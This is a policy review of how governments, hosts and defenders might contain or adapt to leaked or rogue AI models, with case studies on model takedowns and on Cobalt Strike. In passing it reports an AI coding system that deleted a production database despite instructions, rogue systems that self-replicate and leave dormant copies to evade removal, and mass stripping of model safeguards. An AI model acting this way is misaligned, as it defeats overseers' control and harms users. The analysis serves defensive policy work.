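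For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political level, but concedes that such confidence might not come quickly. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for this class, since a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. One response is to make shutdowns less harmful by preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that leaders might be more willing to order one in time.

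### The problem of noticing early enough

A ladder of responses works best if officials notice the problem while the lower rungs are still enough. Gruetzemacher leaves detection, verification and international coordination out of the framework and acknowledges that these are significant gaps.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Current detection relies on developers testing their models and monitoring them afterwards, which works less well for open models.

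Late detection also undermines the Class 1 measures, which assume that the system still depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes that once an agent has begun copying itself beyond the machines it started on, "there is no single off switch". The paper adds that a rogue frontier system would first have to copy or recreate its weights, and might need specialised hardware to run them. That would give responders more time with the most capable systems than with small ones.

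If officials wait until the damage justifies a severe measure, the measure may no longer work, but if they act earlier, they have only a forecast of damage to justify it. Gruetzemacher doesn't resolve this problem, which seems to me the framework's most serious weakness for adversarial cases.

### Removing the threat before lifting the restrictions

If a network shutdown stops a rogue system without destroying it, the system may resume operating when officials restore the network. The framework therefore adds a step called threat neutralisation, in which responders eliminate the threat before they relax containment.

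After an accident, removing the system might only require disabling whatever allowed a group of agents to coordinate. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove, because it might have left dormant copies that would restart once conditions improved. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. Another proposal, still hypothetical, is to build a second AI system to find and remove the rogue one, but it might need to be about as unconstrained as its target. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, at enormous cost.

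Once a model's weights are published, every saved copy is in effect a dormant copy, so neutralisation can never finish. Containment still has two sensible uses. Responders can keep up measures that cause little disruption, such as refusing to rent servers to known criminals, for as long as people have the model. Or they can briefly use a more disruptive measure to gain time for a lasting fix, such as repairing a software flaw that the model's users are exploiting. A long network shutdown makes sense for neither purpose.

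### Apollo's playbook

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, focus on limiting what an AI system can do before anyone loses control of it. They distinguish three levels of severity. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to stop, as when an AI coding system deleted a production database after being told not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

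To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and identified 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. In eight of these the damage was bounded, and the other four ended in human extinction. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security had used for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

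Bounded loss of control resembles Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" category. The top categories match less closely, because Gruetzemacher allows that people might permanently lose control without dying out.

The degrees are meant to reflect both an incident's severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. But Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so their chart cannot represent an incident that does moderate harm and is very hard to stop. They leave such cases to future research. This gap matters here because a leaked model that criminals use for years could easily be such a case.

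The playbook has three simpler levers: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is what people use the system for and where. A system that transcribes a military archive is less worrying than one that helps to choose targets. Affordances are the tools and resources a system can reach, and permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, a system with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires. They chose these levers because researchers still disagree about which abilities would lead to loss of control, and companies can limit access without settling that question.

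They do not expect the limits to hold forever. A system with more access is usually more useful, so competition will push companies to grant more, and an advanced system might persuade people to grant it more. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access that a malfunction could lead to disaster. They call for emergency response plans that governments could easily carry out, but do not work out what the plans should contain.

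Someone running a stolen model on their own machine chooses its tools and permissions, so the developer no longer controls them. But whichever model an attacker uses, a bank can still decide what outside software may do to its accounts, and a company can limit what an intruder can reach with one employee's password.

### A leaked model on rented servers

In this invented example, someone leaks the weights of a model about as large as Kimi K3. A criminal group removes its safeguards and rents 24 chips from a cloud company under a false name. The group uses the model to break into companies' networks and extort money, and also sells access to other criminals.

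Parts of this business already exist. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground marketplaces sell AI-powered hacking services and models stripped of their restrictions. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) reports that unstructured prompting is still the dominant approach on underground forums, which suggests that a person is usually directing the model.

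That makes the example a poor fit for both frameworks. The criminals control the model even though its developer no longer does, so the system is not operating outside anyone's control. If the group did 5 million dollars of damage a week, or 260 million a year, it would take more than five years to reach Apollo's 1.4-billion-dollar line. Until then, the incident would count as a deviation when judged by its cost, even though a deviation is supposed to be easy to stop.

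The escalation ladder is still a better guide than the circuit-breaker, because the criminals will adapt to whatever responders do. Nobody would cut off a country's electricity to stop an extortion gang, and of the five dependencies, only data centres and networks are useful places to intervene.

| Measure | Made for | Use against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Banning users, filtering outputs | Hosted models | None on the leaked copy, though the developer can still protect its hosted version |
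| Suspending rented servers | Leaked and open models in the cloud | Stops the service until the group finds another host |
| Identity checks on very large customers | Customers using a lot of computing power | Misses 24 chips |
| Automatic circuit-breakers | Fast accidents | The group can rent again |
| Shutting down a cloud region or network | A system spread across infrastructure | Does far more damage than the group |
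| Shutting down power or factories | A system threatening human control | None that could justify the harm |
| Limiting permissions | AI systems that an organisation deploys itself | Can reduce the damage at a target, if the target applies the limits to its own network |

Closing the group's cloud account costs almost nothing. If taking a whole cloud region offline for a day cost its other customers 50 million dollars, that would equal ten weeks of the group's extortion, and the group could be working from another region the next morning.

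The group could also open an account with another company. To make the suspension last, perhaps thirty cloud companies would have to recognise the same customer and refuse to serve it. This response doesn't clearly fit any of Gruetzemacher's classes, which go from disrupting one data centre to restricting infrastructure on a large scale, on the assumption that an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many. Thirty companies closing one account each would cause very little disruption, but they would need to share information quickly, and most of them would have seen no sign of trouble themselves.

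Human criminals want to be paid and can be arrested, weaknesses that a rogue AI system might not have. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, notes that commercial AI providers close accounts linked to malicious activity and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. It also reports that attackers respond by stealing access or finding free or unguarded computing. A cloud company cannot close an account that the attackers never opened, so responders would have to find the owners of the misused machines and persuade them to secure those machines.

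If the police arrest the group and seize its servers, they end this series of attacks. But other people still have the weights, perhaps including some of the group's former customers, so the cloud companies would have to keep looking for the next group that tried to rent machines for the same purpose.

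## The case for hardening society and equipping defenders

Cloud companies can cut off only the criminals they can find, and they can't cut off someone who runs a small model on a home computer. When a bank fixes a flaw in its own software, neither kind of attacker can exploit it, and the bank doesn't need to know who has the model or which model it is. Supporters of hardening therefore want most of the effort after a release to go into protecting targets and equipping their defenders. *Small models, big threats* (2026) proposes social measures such as better incident reporting because models that run on little hardware fall outside rules based on computing power.

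### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the general case for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). By adaptation they mean reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They compare this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

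They trace harm through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Training bans and access limits act on the first two steps. After a release, people can still act on the other three. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure:

| Type of measure | What it reduces | Examples |
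|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Initial harm | Using AI to find and patch flaws; sharing warnings between organisations |
| Remedy | Wider effects | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid; compensation |

The three types correspond to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success in the earlier formula for expected harm.

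Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to get harder as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, so a rule covering models on that scale would have applied to one company at first and soon to dozens. Eventually it might apply to private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Restrictions also hinder good uses, because a model that knows no virology is less useful to a scientist working on a vaccine as well as to a terrorist.

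The paper offers its measures to help people think of options and doesn't claim that these particular ones would work. Adaptation can also be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could become permanent in the meantime.

### Restriction as a way to buy time

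In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues from the same trend that keeping a particular ability out of the wrong hands gets harder over time. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep terrorists from gaining a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that a task may need a world-class cluster at first and run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

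Toner imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Barnett starts from the same falling costs and concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research too, while Toner thinks they should treat restriction as temporary and use the delay well.

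Toner calls the delay an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between a capability first appearing in a restricted model and becoming freely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Infrastructure companies could rework their security, and software firms could build the newest models into defensive products. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

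Defenders get more time if developers hold a capable model back for longer or if researchers forecast the capability sooner. In 2025, Toner thought this buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's own tests.

A delay is valuable only if people can finish a defence in time, and Toner doesn't promise that they can. Attacks could still do enormous damage if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if infrastructure companies find their security very hard to overhaul. The essay also excludes AI systems that escape human control. Societies have long experience of criminals getting better tools, but no experience of machines more capable than people.

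### What defenders need besides time

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares such a head start to a lockdown. China suppressed Covid-19 within its borders for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

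To avoid wasting the buffer, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who gets help first. They suggest water and power companies, and security firms whose products protect many customers. Someone then has to turn a general model into a tool that an organisation such as a hospital can use without disrupting care. The US health research agency ARPA-H is investing more than 40 million dollars in such tools for hospitals, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them in. The tool also has to reach organisations with few technical staff, which may mean sending engineers to install it. Security companies have little reason to do this on their own, because there are few such customers and each needs something different.

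The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes resilience part of the decision to release weights. It compares the danger from a model, given its abilities and likely users, with the harm society can safely absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next if defences improved enough.

Hardening society and equipping defenders is reasonable in principle, but nobody can yet measure resilience well enough to rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) had to narrow its scope to AI agents to define measurable indicators.

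### Open models as part of the defence

Some people go further and argue that publishing weights improves security, because defenders get the models too. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies made this argument in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, and the published letter had more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

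Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their data. Its security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. If more teams have a model, more can look for flaws in other software and in the model itself. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face, a signatory that hosts AI models, had just used an open model to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help.

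The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer can no longer control them.

Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says testing would have to be global to be effective.

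Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open ones. Amodei's tests would help settle what a model can do, but they would be less help in working out who will use it, how quickly, and who already has something similar.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that people worried about open models should state their forecast and wait, on the expectation that governments will ban open weights once criminals have done serious harm with them. That may be good political advice, but a ban would not remove the copies of published models already on thousands of disks. Waiting works only if the first serious harm comes from a model much weaker than those that could cause a catastrophe.

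### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the dispute mathematically. Withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get something equally useful elsewhere. A small hospital has fewer options than a state agency or large criminal group, which might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train its own model on a hosted model's outputs.

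In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights ends the wait at once. If the capability is worth q to the group, then:

capability added by publication, after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Suppose well-resourced attackers wait six months on average (λ = 2) and defenders wait two years (λ = 0.5). Opportunistic attackers have no other source (λ = 0). The capability is worth 1 to each group. These numbers are invented. After one year:

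| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 86% | 0.14 |
| Defenders | 39% | 0.61 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 1.00 |

In this case, withholding the model delays defenders more than well-resourced attackers. If the capability is equally useful to both, this happens exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey gets the same condition by adding up the future time each group has the capability, giving earlier time more weight.

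That alone doesn't justify publication, because opportunistic attackers also gain a full unit of capability. Suppose each unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when defenders have it and causes one unit when well-resourced attackers have it. Across these two groups, publication then prevents 0.47 units more harm than it causes. If opportunistic attackers cause 0.3 units of harm with their gain, publication still has a net benefit of 0.17. If they cause 0.6, it has a net harm of 0.13, not counting the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Commey also shows that, with the same waiting times, publication adds more to well-resourced attackers than to defenders if the capability is five times as useful to the attackers.

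A developer could instead give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. They get a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the developer waits τ years before publishing:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

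With a one-year embargo and the same well-resourced attackers, defenders who need six months on average have a 49 percent chance. Those who need two years have an 18 percent chance, and an endless embargo would raise it only to 20 percent. Slow defenders therefore gain much more from working faster than from a longer embargo.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31 percent, keeping the model hosted in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Safeguards did well because they deter casual misuse, even though Commey assumed that skilled attackers would remove them.

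These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for illustration. Keeping the AI model hosted was best in 32 percent of cases with wider ranges, but in only 8 percent with narrower ones. Nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders wait for a substitute, so Commey's model can't show that the letter's signatories are right. They would need evidence that serious attackers have other routes, and that defenders' gains outweigh the harm from opportunistic attackers.

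### Patching software and protecting people

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used it privately to find and patch flaws, and they might have needed only a few weeks' head start. Developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take much longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building the defence would take years even in the best case.

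Nobody can patch millions of human bodies the way a software company patches millions of computers, so adaptation to biological attacks has to rely more on controlling materials and on protective equipment. Such equipment works against many pathogens, including new ones. But governments would need to have most of this in place before a dangerous model came out.

Astral Codex Ten argues for less worry, because most bioterrorists have been inept. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median number of deaths is zero. The blog predicts that AI will make attacks slightly deadlier before it makes them vastly deadlier, which would give governments a warning. It acknowledges that the main weakness of this argument is the rarity of attempts. AI could improve enormously between one attempt and the next, so the first clear warning might be a catastrophe.

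### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

Even software defenders can fall behind. Glasswing's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Aspen Digital. Anthropic had reported about 530 of them to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among all of Glasswing's findings.

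Partial repair can protect a target less than it seems to. Suppose a company's software has five flaws that an attacker could use, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being fixed in time. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one remains. Even if each flaw has a 95 percent chance of being fixed in time, there is still a 23 percent chance that at least one remains.

Attackers don't use most flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Defenders who predict well which flaws attackers will choose can get much of the benefit of fixing every flaw by fixing a small share of them.

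Defenders may have little time to patch a flaw. Attackers exploited one flaw, which an AI agent had found, within four days of its disclosure. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out what it repairs, and Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier. A published patch may therefore put a hospital in more danger until the hospital installs it.

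Rushing can also do harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration as signs that hurried patches are breaking things. This strengthens the case for measures that don't depend on finding each flaw first, such as limiting what an intruder can reach and keeping working backups.

### Defenders have to use the models

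An open model is little help to a defender who can't run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, though 24 would be enough to hold its files. A small hospital could pay another company to run the model, but it might then have to send that company sensitive data that the open model was supposed to let it keep in-house.

Defenders also have to check what a model finds and fix the flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A small water company can't hire that many people. Aspen Digital warns that giving defenders models without the capacity to check the results produces "noise without signal".

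Aspen Digital points out that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems, plenty of computing power and far more people than attackers. But those people are spread across thousands of organisations, and an attacker can choose the one that has done least to protect itself. A new open model could therefore help the average defender more than the average attacker and still lead to more successful attacks. Governments that want open models to strengthen defence would do well to fund the organisations slowest to improve their security, starting with those that supply water, power and medical care.

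## Can the spread of copies be cut enough to matter?

Hardening protects a target however many people have the model, but containment helps only if responders can reduce the number who use it. Supporters of prevention doubt that they can. Companies and police forces have tried several times to withdraw AI models or hacking tools that people had already copied, and those attempts provide some evidence on whether responders can reduce use.

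### LLaMA

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, someone posted the weights as a torrent. People who download a torrent get pieces of it from one another's computers, so there is no central copy for a company to delete.

Meta targeted ordinary websites instead. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, where programmers share code, to remove a project called llama-dl. Other users had copied the project to their own accounts, and Meta alleged that most of those copies also infringed its rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 linked projects. It published the notice the next day, so a cooperative host can act quickly and on a large scale.

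The notice didn't affect the torrent or files people had already saved. In July 2023 Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, which removed most of the reason to look for the leaked version. It's therefore hard to say how much a longer campaign of notices would have reduced use of the leaked model.

Copyright is also of limited use for stopping the spread of copies. Meta could use it because it hadn't given the public permission to share LLaMA. A developer that publishes weights under a licence that allows people to share copies can't later claim that doing so infringes its copyright.

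### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, has been "particularly implicated" in the production of child abuse images, according to IEEE Spectrum. Stanford researchers found links to such images in the database that developers used to train it and other image models, and wanted the affected models withdrawn.

In August 2024, the company Runway removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of old research models.

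The removal seems to have delayed most people by a few minutes. Some software stopped working because it looked up the model's settings on Runway's page. On 30 August a developer, dn6, told users that the software would still work if they had saved the model on their own machines, and that everyone else could point it to another copy. When a user called aki0327 later reported that the page had disappeared, someone replied with a link to another Hugging Face page with the same content.

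This was a very weak test of containment, because Runway deleted only one page and Hugging Face left the other copies up. It still shows that a developer acting alone can achieve little once other people have the files.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had much more to remove. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* describes a study that found nearly 35,000 models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many such models are small add-on files that adjust a general image generator to draw a particular person.

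In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Civitai had given uploaders a short warning before the deletions. Its users were already organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Someone shared a program that could upload models in batches. The users gave the copies dull names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could find a deleted model's new address.

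Roughly one in ten deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media checked. The true share may have been higher, since 404 Media counted only the copies it found on one site and people were still adding more. People had also probably saved the most popular models first, which would make the ban less effective than the count suggests. If, hypothetically, the tenth that came back had accounted for 60 percent of all downloads, the ban would have made only 40 percent of the use harder.

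An earlier change of rules had even less effect on new uploads. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 listings for harmful image models from eight sites, counting each copy separately. The listings included models for sexual content, copyright infringement and violence as well as deepfakes. Civitai tightened its safety rules on 23 April 2025, but the site gained 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May.

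On 24 April, however, a large batch of listings from Civitai appeared on an archive site that has no published content rules. The batch made up nearly half of all the harmful listings that Wang and colleagues dated to that month. They interpret this as developers moving to the archive. But every listing there is a copy from somewhere else, so a few people copying in bulk could have produced the batch.

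Of the 8,318 harmful listings on the archive, 997 (12 percent) were for models that Civitai had already removed. This percentage does not measure the share of Civitai's removals that failed.

### What people used afterwards

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence on use. The researchers studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images of real people. In 41 days of posts from January to March 2026, well after Civitai's ban, they identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos.

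Users of the board had shared links to 1,451 sexually explicit models that still worked. Almost all of the links (98.7 percent) led to a single archive. Of the models shared through it, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on keeping harmful models from being published, because deleting them later does little.

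The 63 percent figure makes removal look less effective than it is. Cui and colleagues could study only links that still worked, so their sample left out any model that had become impossible to find. To measure how well removal works, researchers would have to start with a list of deleted models and check how many people could still find each one. The Zurich researchers had such a list of Civitai's deletions, which they gave to 404 Media.

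The forum also shows how newer technology can make a ban less effective. Models of particular people mostly depicted female celebrities, who have plenty of photographs online to train on. But 56 percent of the images and videos on the board depicted people who weren't celebrities. Newer tools can make a sexual video of someone from one ordinary photograph, without a model trained on that person. Even if Civitai's ban had removed every copy of every model it covered, it would have done little for these victims.

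### How a host can recognise a copy

404 Media found the renamed models through the lookup website that Civitai's users had built, where people can search by a model's name, old address or hash. A hash is a file's digital fingerprint, and renaming the file doesn't change it. Civitai had published a hash for every model, so anyone with the list of deleted models could look for exact copies.

Hugging Face could do the same automatically by checking each new upload against a list of banned hashes. It would first have to decide what to ban. At the time of 404 Media's report on the re-uploads, Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people. Wang and colleagues want sites to share the hashes of models they remove, so that other sites learn of each ban.

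Exact matching is easy to defeat, even by accident. The software group Comfy-Org archives the model that Runway removed and offers two versions on its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page. One is identical to Runway's file and has the same hash. The other stores the weights in a smaller 16-bit format, which rounds a weight of 0.1234567 to about 0.12347. This rounding completely changes the hash but hardly affects the pictures the model generates.

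A host could catch that copy by comparing the weights themselves, since they are nearly the same. This takes more computing, and it gets less useful as people modify models further. Developers made almost all of the harmful models in Wang and colleagues' collection by adapting a few popular image generators, which other people adapt for harmless purposes. A close match would therefore show only that two models have the same ancestor, and the host would still need to test whether the model makes child abuse images.

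Descriptions are even less reliable. On Hugging Face, 80 percent of the collections that held files for the archive had a blank description or none. Some developers misspell sensitive words to avoid filters. A few others fill their descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly so that they can find stolen copies with a search engine and partly because the phrases might get a copy deleted on a strictly moderated site. A thief can defeat this by leaving out the description.

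### Hosting sites as a chokepoint

The archive links to other sites for most of its files instead of storing them itself, and it instructs uploaders in its guide to use Hugging Face as the main host for models. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to Hugging Face and found that only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Two of the collections contained the same 9,982 files, close to Hugging Face's limit for one folder.

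This makes hosting a better chokepoint than the number of copies suggests. If Hugging Face closed those 424 accounts and blocked the hashes of their files, thousands of links would stop working. The uploaders would still have the models on their own disks, and could change the files slightly to evade the hash block or find a host with looser rules. But they would have to upload everything again, and users would have to find the new links.

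*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers create harmful models, but distribution sites do the most to make them accessible. These sites may in turn depend on other companies. Civitai, for example, didn't ban models of real people despite years of criticism, but did so once payment companies pressured it.

Other hosts have to agree to cooperate before anyone announces a ban. Civitai's warning was fair to people who had uploaded legitimate work, but it also gave users time to save the models. For a model that could cause serious harm, the main hosts would do better to remove it at the same time and hear appeals afterwards.

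### Language models without safeguards

Hosts have mostly not tried to remove altered language models. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported, in an investigation republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, that people had used one free tool to make more than 3,500 altered models. These had been downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 times each. Both totals come from the tool's creator. The download total also doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, since one person may download many and automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly.

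Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the same general method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The tenfold rise shows how quickly altered models multiply when a popular host accepts them and altering one takes minutes, but it isn't evidence that removal fails.

A host that removed every altered model would hinder defenders as well as attackers. Security researchers use models that don't refuse, and the police could use them to simulate an attack. GitHub says it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that someone could use to develop malware because of its value for education and security.

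The tool's creator is already working to keep it available in case hosts start removing altered models. By the time a ban began, many copies would probably already be saved elsewhere, as happened with Civitai.

### Cobalt Strike

The best example of partial success involves Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool that security firms buy to imitate attackers and test their customers' defences. Someone who gets it onto a victim's computer can control that computer from a remote server. Criminals have used pirated copies for years. One group used the tool to attack Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80 percent of its IT system. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* says that criminals used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

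In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a court order that let them seize and block servers and web addresses linked to pirated copies of the software. They worked with Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security warnings. Microsoft had previously targeted the servers behind one family of malware at a time. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the new aim as removing the pirated copies themselves, wherever in the world they were hosted.

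The partners took over more than 200 web addresses, so that infected computers trying to reach the criminals contacted a harmless server instead. They also sent notices to hosting companies and automated much of the finding and reporting of servers.

Police forces joined in with a week of action in June 2024. They targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet companies in 27 countries, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances, or 86 percent, were offline. The operation took more than two and a half years to prepare.

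### Did pirated copies fall by 80 percent?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* doesn't explain how the company counted them. It probably counted the servers that control infected computers, because outsiders can detect those but can't see files on criminals' disks.

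Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks such servers, publishes its own count every six months. The figures below come from its *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) and from later editions with counts to June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Sliver is a rival tool that does much the same job.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
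| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 4,013 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

These counts don't show an 80 percent fall by March 2025. If the 3,737 servers in late 2024 were the remaining 20 percent, there would have been about 18,700 in early 2023. But Spamhaus found only 16,796 servers for all kinds of malware in that half-year. Its Cobalt Strike count also rose in the year after the police operation.

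Fortra could still be right, because the two organisations may have measured different things. Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months, while Fortra may have counted how many were running at one time:

servers running at one time = new servers per week × average weeks each one stays up

Suppose criminals set up 150 servers a week, or about 3,900 in six months, which is close to Spamhaus' counts. If each server lasts five weeks (an invented figure), 750 are running at any moment. If hosting companies start removing servers after one week, the number running falls by 80 percent to 150, even though criminals set up as many as before. Fortra says the average time from finding a server to taking it down has fallen below one week in the United States and below two weeks worldwide, but it doesn't say how long this took before.

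Even this would matter, because an attacker who has to rebuild a server every week has less time to move through a hospital's network and may lose access to computers they have already infected.

By the first half of 2026, Spamhaus' count of Cobalt Strike servers had also fallen 80 percent from its level in late 2023. But the number of Sliver servers nearly quadrupled over the same period, so the combined total for the two tools fell only 36 percent. Spamhaus leaves open whether the fall in Cobalt Strike came from disruption, a change in attackers' tactics, or both.

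The latest drop may also look larger than it was. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a brief jump in servers from one new organisation's networks in December 2025, which could have raised the count for that half-year. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the servers the company detected for tools of this kind that year, but cautions that the yearly figures are hard to compare because the company keeps adding new tools to its searches.

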